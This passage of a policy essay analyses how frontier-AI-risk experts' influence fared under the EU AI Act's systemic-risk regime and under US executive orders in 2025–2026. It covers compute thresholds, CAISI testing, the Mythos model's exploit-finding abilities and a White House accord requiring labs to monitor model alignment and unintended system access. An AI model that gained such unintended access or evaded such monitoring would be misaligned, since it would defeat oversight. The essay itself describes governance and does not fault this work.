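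Keeping the enforcer short of staff is a form of drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, give the example of an agency that gets no more inspectors as the industry grows. Narrowing the guidance is conversion, because someone actively changes what the rule means. Postponing a date written into the Act is a revision, and has to go through the same procedure as a repeal. So the tactics people call "erosion" are not equally easy, and delay is the hardest.

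Galvin and Hacker expect more drift where many actors can block a decision, because those actors can block an update as well as a repeal. They add that blocking attracts little attention and that voters rarely notice when a rule hasn't been updated. If they are right, the veto points that protect Article 55 from a fast decline also cause the slow one.

But by Hacker's criteria, conversion is the greater danger to the systemic-risk regime. He expects it where a policy delegates its administration or lacks clear aims, and the AI Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, to guidelines and to the companies' own assessments. Conversion doesn't require time to pass, because a new Commission could begin it with one set of guidelines.

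### Why some reforms lose their defenders

Hacker explains how opponents can weaken a law, but not why its supporters would let them. Eric Patashnik has studied that side of the problem. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argued that the political struggle over a major reform continues after its enactment, and asked why some admired reforms last while others do not. In a later article, "The Struggle to Remake Politics", he and the historian Julian Zelizer described how new leaders can undo their predecessors' work by repealing a law, depriving it of resources or passing other measures that make it ineffective.

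Laws last longer, in their account, when they quickly create groups with a reason to defend them. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, was running within a year of its passage in 1965, and its beneficiaries have protected it ever since. Reforms that take something from a well-organised industry to benefit the general public are more vulnerable, because public interest fades after the law passes while the industry prepares to contest it again. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special exemptions. Although George H. W. Bush had been vice president when it passed, he pushed for new corporate tax breaks after being elected president in 1988, and the exemptions eventually returned.

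The systemic-risk regime has the same weakness. It imposes costs on a few rich companies, and its main benefit would be the absence of a disaster, for which voters will not give anyone credit. It was also slow to start, and it owes much to the alarm that followed ChatGPT. Patashnik and Zelizer ask whether Americans would still see the point of the bank regulations that followed the 2008 crash if the stock market were booming ten years later. After a few years without a disaster, opponents of Article 55 could similarly argue that it is unnecessary.

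Other parts of their account suggest that the regime may last. They cite research showing that laws passed by narrow margins are more likely to be amended, whereas Parliament approved the AI Act by a very large majority. They also note that some reforms with diffuse benefits, such as the Clean Air Act and airline deregulation, did last, usually because they changed the institutions around them or gave some businesses a stake in their survival. The AI Office is an institutional change of this kind. Companies that evaluate AI models could also gain a stake in the Act, but it would have been much larger if the Act had made outside assessment compulsory, as the Future of Life Institute asked in 2023.

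### A threshold that nobody updates

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is the clearest place to look for drift. Galvin and Hacker observe that drift is more likely where a law does not update automatically, as with a minimum wage that does not rise with inflation. The threshold likewise stays the same until the Commission changes it.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* how the computation threshold could become a poor guide to danger. They wrote for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. One of their examples is distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well with a fraction of the computation. The smaller model may fall below the threshold but keep many of the large one's dangerous abilities.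 The Commission's guidelines count a distilled model as part of the original if the same company made both, but not if another company did the distilling. In that case, the Commission would have to designate the smaller model individually.

An outdated threshold could also catch too many models. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) reports an estimate that about 25 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025, and that 63 had reached 10^24 by December 2024. As developers use more computation, ordinary models will pass a fixed threshold that only the strongest once reached. Galvin and Hacker recognise that drift can expand a policy as well as shrink it, and two of their four American cases, welfare and disability insurance, expanded. When a threshold catches too many models, companies may have more reason than frontier-risk experts to demand an update.

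The choice of a replacement for the threshold therefore matters as much as whether anyone updates it. Meyers and colleagues recommend that the AI Office reconsider its reliance on computation, and mention the number of users as a simpler measure that is harder to manipulate. That measure would suit people who worry about harm spread across a large public, but it would be a bad measure of the risk that a few people will use a little-known model to build a weapon. Frontier-risk experts would lose influence if the number of users became the main test.

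### A concept whose meaning others supply

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the AI Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, a criticism that bears more directly on conversion. In his account, legislators did not know what harm the most capable models would cause, and they covered their uncertainty with the legal term "systemic risk" instead of settling the question. He wants general-purpose AI to be regulated and does not claim that Europe is retreating.

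Carey supports this with the Act's own definitions. A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This compares models with one another without specifying which abilities are dangerous. The computing threshold is a number, but it also doesn't specify which harms the law is meant to prevent. An annex lists further criteria, including the amount of training data, a model's autonomy and its number of business users, but doesn't explain how to weigh them. Carey borrows a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to call the result an "empty" formula, which gives the impression of a decision while leaving the decision to someone else.

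Industry has some influence over how risks are assessed, because providers carry out the assessments and helped draft the Code of Practice that sets out how to do them. Carey expects providers to favour risks that engineers can measure. As evidence, he points to a draft of the Code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the list companies must assess to a list they need only consider.

His example shows that the concept's vagueness does not always harm frontier-risk experts. Digital-rights groups lost from that change, but dangers that engineers can test for, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, remained covered. Discretion has so far tended to help people who worry about dangerous capabilities, but it could work against them later. A company could argue that loss of human control is too speculative to measure, and a sympathetic AI Office could accept this without any amendment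 to the Act.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, makes a seemingly opposite criticism. In her view, the Act presents unsettled ideas as settled science, which could leave Europe with outdated categories. She notes that the Act's description of systemic risk uses the vocabulary of AI safety without explaining how a model's capabilities lead to harm in practice. The two criticisms are compatible because the Act fixes which models it covers in terms that may become outdated, which allows drift, and leaves open what their developers must guard against, which allows conversion.

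Neither shows that anyone has used these openings to weaken the regime. For that, opponents also need the political will and the opportunity.

### Europe's competitiveness turn

European politics became less favourable to regulation after the AI Act passed. On 9 September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in technology, in part because of its own rules. He criticised the systemic-risk regime, citing the extra duties for models above the computing threshold as an example of excessive precaution and noting that some leading models had already exceeded that threshold. Caroli identifies the report as the basis of the Commission's later campaign to simplify EU law. But the pause Draghi called for in September 2025 concerned the rules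 for high-risk systems, and he said that the Code of Practice had helped to clarify companies' responsibilities.

The change in priorities was most visible at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit series had begun at Bletchley with a focus on severe risks, but the Paris organisers gave much more attention to investment and adoption. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Among European laws, he singled out the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. The summit reduced frontier-risk experts' visibility and access to leaders, but it did not affect Article 55.

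On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced in its new work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. The withdrawal left the systemic-risk regime intact, though it may have removed a way for victims to rely on a breach of Article 55 in court. It was a defeat for supporters of stricter rules, but it also fits the view that binding law protects policies, because the directive was still a proposal and the Commission could drop it without winning a vote.

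The most direct European challenge to the regime came on 3 July 2025. In an open letter, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused the next day. It published the Code a week after the letter, more than two months late, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as scheduled. The companies later got much of the delay they had requested for high-risk systems.

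The United States also put pressure on the EU over its rules. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. In August, after the Commission published the final version, Trump threatened further tariffs on countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), links such threats to European fears that the United States would reduce its military presence. It also cites an estimate that the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels had grown by more than a third in two years, to €151 million, and names Poland and Denmark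 among the governments that favoured deregulation.

Draghi's report, the companies' letter and the American objections to the Code all touched the systemic-risk regime, but none of them stopped its duties from taking effect. The clearest legal losses, the liability proposal and the delayed rules for high-risk systems, were outside that regime. A defender of the slow-decline view could answer that opponents naturally started with the rules that affected the most companies, and that Article 55 will be next. That is possible, but another explanation is that politicians who want fewer rules for European manufacturers may be willing to keep a few for the largest AI developers, most of which are American.

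### What would refute the view

A change in politicians' priorities does not by itself weaken law or practice. Speeches and summits are evidence of access and of what leaders want to be seen doing, but they do not show that the Act requires less of developers, that the AI Office can do less, or that companies test their models less carefully. Hacker's own method requires evidence of such changes. He criticised other scholars for reading rules without examining their effects, and the same criticism applies to relying on speeches. He also had decades of American welfare policy to compare, whereas the duties in Article 55 have applied only since August 2025, which leaves little past performance from which they could have declined.

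The view needs a test, because its supporters can otherwise answer any good news by saying that the decline is still to come. The view would be wrong if the regime gained powers and staff and was used more while the political climate remained hostile. Growth in a friendly climate would be weak evidence against it, as would a larger staff that never examined a model.

Some of these gains have already happened. The AI Office has grown, and the Commission has received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Legislators had scheduled those powers in 2024, so their arrival shows that opponents failed to stop them, not that politicians had renewed their support. The Omnibus, a law intended to reduce regulation, is better evidence because it was decided after the turn. Caroli reports that it gave the AI Office more of the responsibility for enforcing the rules on certain AI systems.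 That is hard to reconcile with a general plan to weaken the AI Office, although the change concerns AI systems, not the duties in Article 55.

The most demanding part of the test is whether the EU uses its legal powers. If the Commission requests information about a dangerous model, examines it and makes its developer change something despite American threats, the slow-decline view will be very hard to defend. If the Scientific Panel's alerts go unanswered, specialist posts stay empty and the AI Office doesn't object when companies drop the harder risks from their assessments, the view will be right even if Article 55 never changes.

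## The view that events matter more than legal form

On a third view, frontier-risk experts' influence depends more on events than on how well the rules hold, which is the focus of the binding-law and slower-decline views. Governments turn to these experts when something happens that makes their warnings credible, and lose interest once attention moves on. The legal instrument makes little difference, because officials have few reasons to use even strong powers in a quiet year.

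No single author defends this whole view. The theory comes from three political scientists, Peter Haas, John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland, who wrote about other subjects. The evidence comes from commentators who describe 2023 or 2026 in similar terms.

### Uncertainty, policy windows and focusing events

This view starts from Haas's claim that uncertainty creates demand for expertise. One of the cases in his special issue was the ozone layer. Officials had to respond to a suspected threat to an invisible layer of gas 7 to 15 miles above the ground, and ordinary political judgement was no help. Atmospheric scientists could explain the threat and also proposed specific policies. In 1985 British researchers reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible.

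Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* helps explain why a proposal can wait for years and then succeed quickly. Kingdon distinguished the problems officials have noticed, the proposals specialists have ready, and the political mood. When all three favour the same change, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. American supporters of public transport promoted it as a solution to whatever problem worried officials at the time, which was first traffic congestion, then pollution, and then the fuel shortages of the 1970s.

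Disasters can open such windows. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied "focusing events", a term Birkland credits to Kingdon, by comparing the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska in 1989, television viewers could easily see the damage. According to Birkland, public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up oil spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and politicians were already divided over nuclear power.

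### ChatGPT and the open letters

Anton Leicht (2024), a policy researcher, applied the idea of a policy window to AI in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, seven weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. He described how organisations concerned with frontier risks saw a window open after ChatGPT's release and worked hard to use it, having made similar arguments for years with less success. *Looking Through a Policy Window With Tinted Glasses*, a study of earlier US AI policy, found that broad calls for attention to ethics had limited practical effect.

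The experts also added to the alarm. More than 30,000 people signed a letter that the Future of Life Institute released in March 2023, which asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Two months later hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites both as signs that people increasingly saw uncontrolled AI as dangerous. By the end of the year Biden had signed the order and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act.

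Leicht concluded that advocates had attempted more than the window of opportunity allowed, and thought they had lost credibility by trying. To justify restrictions on models that did not yet exist, they had to describe vivid dangers. Some officials came to overestimate how soon AI would help someone create a pathogen. When later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates who had stressed it lost standing. An early warning can therefore reduce experts' influence if no event confirms it in time.

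Attention did move on. In February 2026, a member of the Canadian government's task force on AI strategy wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* that only four of the task force's thirty members focused on safety, while the rest were there to discuss growth. But public opinion may not have followed. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with FLI, report polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. If officials lost interest while voters stayed worried, general public concern is not enough to keep a policy window open.

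The timing of ChatGPT's release may also explain why Europe got a law and the United States an executive order. Parliament and the Council were already working on the AI Act, so they could add rules for general-purpose models to it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the Act took more than three years to pass. A law begun in 2023 might have missed the window. Congress had no comparable bill close to passage, and an executive order was the quickest instrument available. On this reading, the difference in legal form that the binding-law view treats as the cause was partly an accident of timing.

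### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company gave only a small group of organisations access. Several commentators treat this as the event that brought safety back into American policy. Officials had earlier mocked such concerns, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes an acquaintance in national security as saying that "No one cared about AI until Mythos". Rinehart, who had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, found the remark irritating but fundamentally true.

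*Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that by June the administration that had revoked Biden's order was asking developers to share new models with it for up to 30 days before release. This is the best evidence for the events view, because neither an election nor a statute can explain the change. The president and the governing party were the same as in January 2025, and Congress had passed no law requiring such reviews.

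Mythos was one of several influences. The Week's *AI* lists it first among three changes behind the shift, and Platformer notes that a public backlash against data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters. The event also did not settle what the government would do. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* reports that the White House cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order.

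### Which events count, and who gains from them

The view risks becoming circular if its supporters call something a focusing event only after policy has changed. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of the research, describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. ChatGPT was a popular product, and Mythos alarmed officials because of what it could do, before anyone had used it to cause a disaster. Both revealed possible future harm, which the overview includes among the effects of focusing events, but unlike an oil spill, neither drew attention mainly because of damage it had already done.

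*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives criteria for judging in advance whether an event will lead to effective restraint. This is more likely if the event is sudden and surprising, if people blame AI for it, if it makes them want less AI development, and if advocates have a policy ready. The amount of harm is a poor guide. The essay estimates that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. A cyberattack might instead lead governments to buy more AI for defence. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also rejects the hope that a smaller disaster will easily win support for the safety movement.

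Even when an event changes policy, frontier-risk experts may not be the ones who benefit. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2024) treats generative AI as a focusing event that strengthened the largest technology companies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that in 2023, when interest in the experts' warnings was high, industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did. The same essay says that Fable 5, a publicly available model derived from Mythos, briefly drew policymakers' attention, but they still worried about the wrong risks.

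Security agencies may also gain influence. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that if civilian bodies lack the capacity to respond, governments will fall back on intelligence services and the military, which prefer secrecy and central control. Frontier-risk experts have long warned of large-scale cyberattacks, so the response to Mythos partly vindicates them. But officials who want advice about hacking may turn to specialists with no interest in the loss of human control of AI.

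More public attention can also reduce experts' influence. John Ikenberry, a contributor to Haas's special issue, studied the economists who helped plan the post-war economy and concluded that experts could agree only in areas removed from the "political whirl". AI policy was more removed from politics in 2021, when few politicians followed it. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that as AI becomes a prominent public issue, ordinary politics will shape the debate more than the technology does. The events view therefore explains when governments act on severe AI risks better than it explains whose advice they follow.

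### Why an event may not be enough

The best objection to this view is that an event gives a government a reason to act but not the means. A regulator with a statute in force can demand information as soon as an alarming model appears, while a government without one must start by asking for cooperation. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes this point about the White House's request that Anthropic stop expanding access to Mythos. The White House had no specific authority to block a release and no threshold for deciding when to do so, and in theory Anthropic could have ignored the request. By contrast, Uuk lists powers under the AI Act to evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

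The law also affects which dangers officials find out about. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Trump had discarded the reporting duty in Biden's order before the government had to react to Mythos. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that if a company found dangerous biological abilities in its next model and had no duty to report them, it might hesitate to approach an administration that had treated Anthropic so unpredictably. Officials would lose time they needed to prepare. With a reporting duty, they might learn of the danger before it became a public event.

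Mythos is not an example of the European advantage, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, almost four months after Anthropic's announcement. The US government could also do more than make requests. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Mythos and Fable 5 through export controls, which were not designed for this purpose, and it lifted the controls less than three weeks later. This power was considerable, but nobody could predict how officials would use it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises this volatility and argues that it did not improve security.

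Some preparation is possible without a statute. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the US government early access to their models, and the government already had a body to test them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the renamed AI Safety Institute. Leicht had argued in 2024 that advocates should have put more effort into such institutions and less into early regulation, so that governments would have trusted expertise at the next opportunity for policy. In 2026, Leicht, writing with Phillips-Robins, still wanted to start with voluntary reviews at CAISI but expected that Congress would eventually have to provide money, reporting rules and safety standards.

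On this account, an event creates the will to act, and existing laws and institutions determine what officials can do before attention fades. The events view and the binding-law view then disagree mainly about quiet periods, when a regulator has powers but no recent scandal to justify using them.

### What each view predicts

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a useful test of this view because the Commission proposed it before Mythos and legislators finished it afterwards. If events matter most, the final text should be at least as strict on the most capable models as the proposal was. An unchanged Article 55 would also fit the binding-law view, so the negotiators' reasons matter as well as the result.

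The American response to Mythos is a limited test of these views, because the binding-law and events views both allow for a sudden response. They differ on whether the response will last without a statute. The slower-decline view is about Europe and predicts little about the US. The last column of the table shows where the views differ.

| Question | Binding law | Slower decline | Events | Do the views really differ? |
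|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when the EU law is reopened? | Article 55 survives, because weakening it requires broad agreement | Legislators delay or narrow the duties for the most capable models | The rules weaken in a quiet period, and hold or tighten after an alarming event | **Yes**, if opponents seriously try to weaken Article 55 |
| Do the detailed rules keep the experts' aims? | Mostly, because the Code must give effect to the duties in the Act | Less with each revision, starting with risks that are hard to measure | They follow the danger most recently in the news | **Yes**, especially on loss of human control |
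| Does the regulator use its powers? | Yes, including when there has been no public alarm | Rarely, and without imposing serious costs on a large developer | After incidents, but little between them | **Yes**, though separating law from events requires a quiet period |
| What does the US do after an alarming event? | It improvises, and its measures are easy to reverse | No clear prediction | It turns back to testing and expert advice, even without a statute | **Partly**: the disagreement is about how long the response lasts |
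| Do statutes outlast executive policy elsewhere? | Yes, particularly after a change of government | The text lasts, but governments postpone or neglect it | Not by much, because support for both depends on recent events | **Yes**, if the comparison covers enforcement as well as text |

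## What the United States reversed in 2025 and restored in 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order under which developers can show the government their strongest models early. Some of the gains frontier-risk experts had made in the United States outlasted the revocation, and the only one that placed a legal duty on developers has not been restored. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, described the sequence as "a full circle, completed in 17 months", which wrongly suggests that the experts lost their gains in 2025 and recovered them in 2026.

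### What the revocation ended

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed a document cancelling 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It instructed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

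The main loss was developers' duty to report on their largest models. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce had proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final version, so officials had nothing to repeal. A final rule would have outlasted the revocation, although Congress can overturn a very recent rule by simple majorities.

Agencies had already carried out much of the rest of the order. In October 2024 the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed more than 100 of its tasks on schedule, including the Department of Homeland Security's report on AI and weapons of mass destruction. The National Academies published their study of AI and biosecurity in March 2025, two months after the revocation. Revoking the order could not undo this work, but it removed the instruction to act on it.

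Biden's officials had written a framework for made-to-order DNA under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. But two months later, his administration's action plan still called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

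The AI Safety Institute had started work under Biden's order, but it belonged to NIST and did not close when the order ended. It still lost people and status. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, Reuters reported that the institute's staff would not be in the American delegation to the Paris summit, and other press reports said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. The institute was only a year old, so its staff were especially exposed, but reports of a plan do not establish how many people it lost. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety" from its instructions to the institute's outside research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

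In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The testing programme survived. CAISI's list of tasks, which has hardly changed since, includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", the same dangers the institute had concentrated on. The word "demonstrable" is less favourable to experts who worry about loss of control, since nobody can fully demonstrate that danger before it happens.

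Other tasks on the list, published in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, have a different purpose. CAISI must assess foreign models, look for back doors in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. The last task could include opposing Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, so an institution that frontier-risk experts helped to win in Washington may now work against what they won in Brussels. (The title of the page is the centre's newest name. Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the name CAISI remains in use.)

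In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which gave CAISI the additional work of evaluating the most capable models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, and checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The plan also called for research into interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and into ways of keeping AI systems under control. Frontier-risk researchers had wanted both for years. Under the same plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "diversity, equity and inclusion" from its guidance on AI risk.

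Of the two camps that had asked for similar rules in 2023, the one worried mainly about bias and misinformation therefore lost more. Its influence came closer to collapse because it lost its place in federal policy. Those worried about weapons and cyberattacks lost the reporting duty and much of their standing in the White House, but kept a testing body and a research agenda.

### The return to testing before release

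Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in April 2026, found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that were unknown to the software's makers, according to Tom's Hardware. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Anthropic was then fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon contract, so officials had no obvious wish to promote its products. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that by early May the administration was about to adopt many of the policies it had criticised under Biden.

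On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. It can hardly have done most of these in the few weeks since Mythos, so the testing that began under Biden must have continued through the supposed collapse.

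The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 also survived, although CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a site on government technology. They may have survived partly because they were never binding. The government did not have to force either company to continue, and the new administration had little reason to cancel a service that burdened developers so little. Mythos then increased demand for CAISI's work. If the government had closed CAISI in 2025, officials would have had to find testers, secure facilities and willing companies after Mythos had already caused alarm.

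### An order cancelled, then signed

The administration next planned an executive order. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who still had influence with the president. Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that a "voluntary" review would become a licensing system, slow American companies and help China. One source told reporters that Trump hated regulation and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive term for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

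Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a new order without a ceremony. It differed little from the cancelled version, although Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the earlier text as stricter. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable changes. The Secretary of Commerce gained a formal place in the consultations, and the maximum period of government access to a model before its wider release fell from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had asked for 14 days.

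Axios also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, pushed for the clause against licensing. But Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same clause from the draft that leaked in May, so Sacks did not win it between the two versions. His visible gain was the shorter period. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to work for Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had prevailed on timing but lost overall, since Trump signed practically the same document.

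The episode supports the events view on one point, because Mythos led a president who disliked the idea to issue an order. It also shows that a single phone call could delay the policy and cut the review period by two-thirds, without any official having to publish reasons or invite comments. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that as long as a phone call can change executive policy, stable policy will have to come from Congress.

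### The terms of Order 14409

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defence of government computers, but its third section deals with new models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" would receive it early.

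The 30-day period in the order runs until the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, such as banks or utilities that need to repair their software. News reports often described it as the time before public release. Just Security points out that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else. If companies cooperate, a model could be withheld from the public indefinitely without anyone breaking the 30-day limit.

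The last part of the section provides that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite this section as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not stop them from using another law.

Order 14409 is weaker than Biden's order in most respects. Biden's order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever harm it might cause. Trump's only invites cooperation, and it covers only models that are good at cyber operations. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order gives developers no new reason to submit it.

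The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes the opposite view. It calls the new order a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's because the benchmarks measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is a technical advance over the 10^26 figure, but the benchmarks are classified, so outsiders cannot check them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, check the assessments. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that an administration could use so much discretion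 against a company it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

### How voluntary the framework was

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it did so after reviewing national-security concerns.

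On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary licensing regime in practice, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6.

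The administration finished the framework by 3 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that day that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, and that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, reached the same verdict in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as the Foundation for American Innovation, which usually has different political allies.

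The text of Order 14409 alone therefore gives a misleading picture of American policy. The government had more control over model releases in the summer of 2026 than it had under Biden, whose order required reports but did not let officials hold back a model. Yet frontier-risk experts outside government could not see which tests the government used or argue that a decision was mistaken. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions, made without clear rules, in particular companies. Frontier-risk experts might welcome some of these interventions, but they could not count on the government to make similar ones in the future.

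### The September accord

The administration next addressed what companies do inside their own laboratories. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed in February. Neither article lists Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

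The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it gains access to computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

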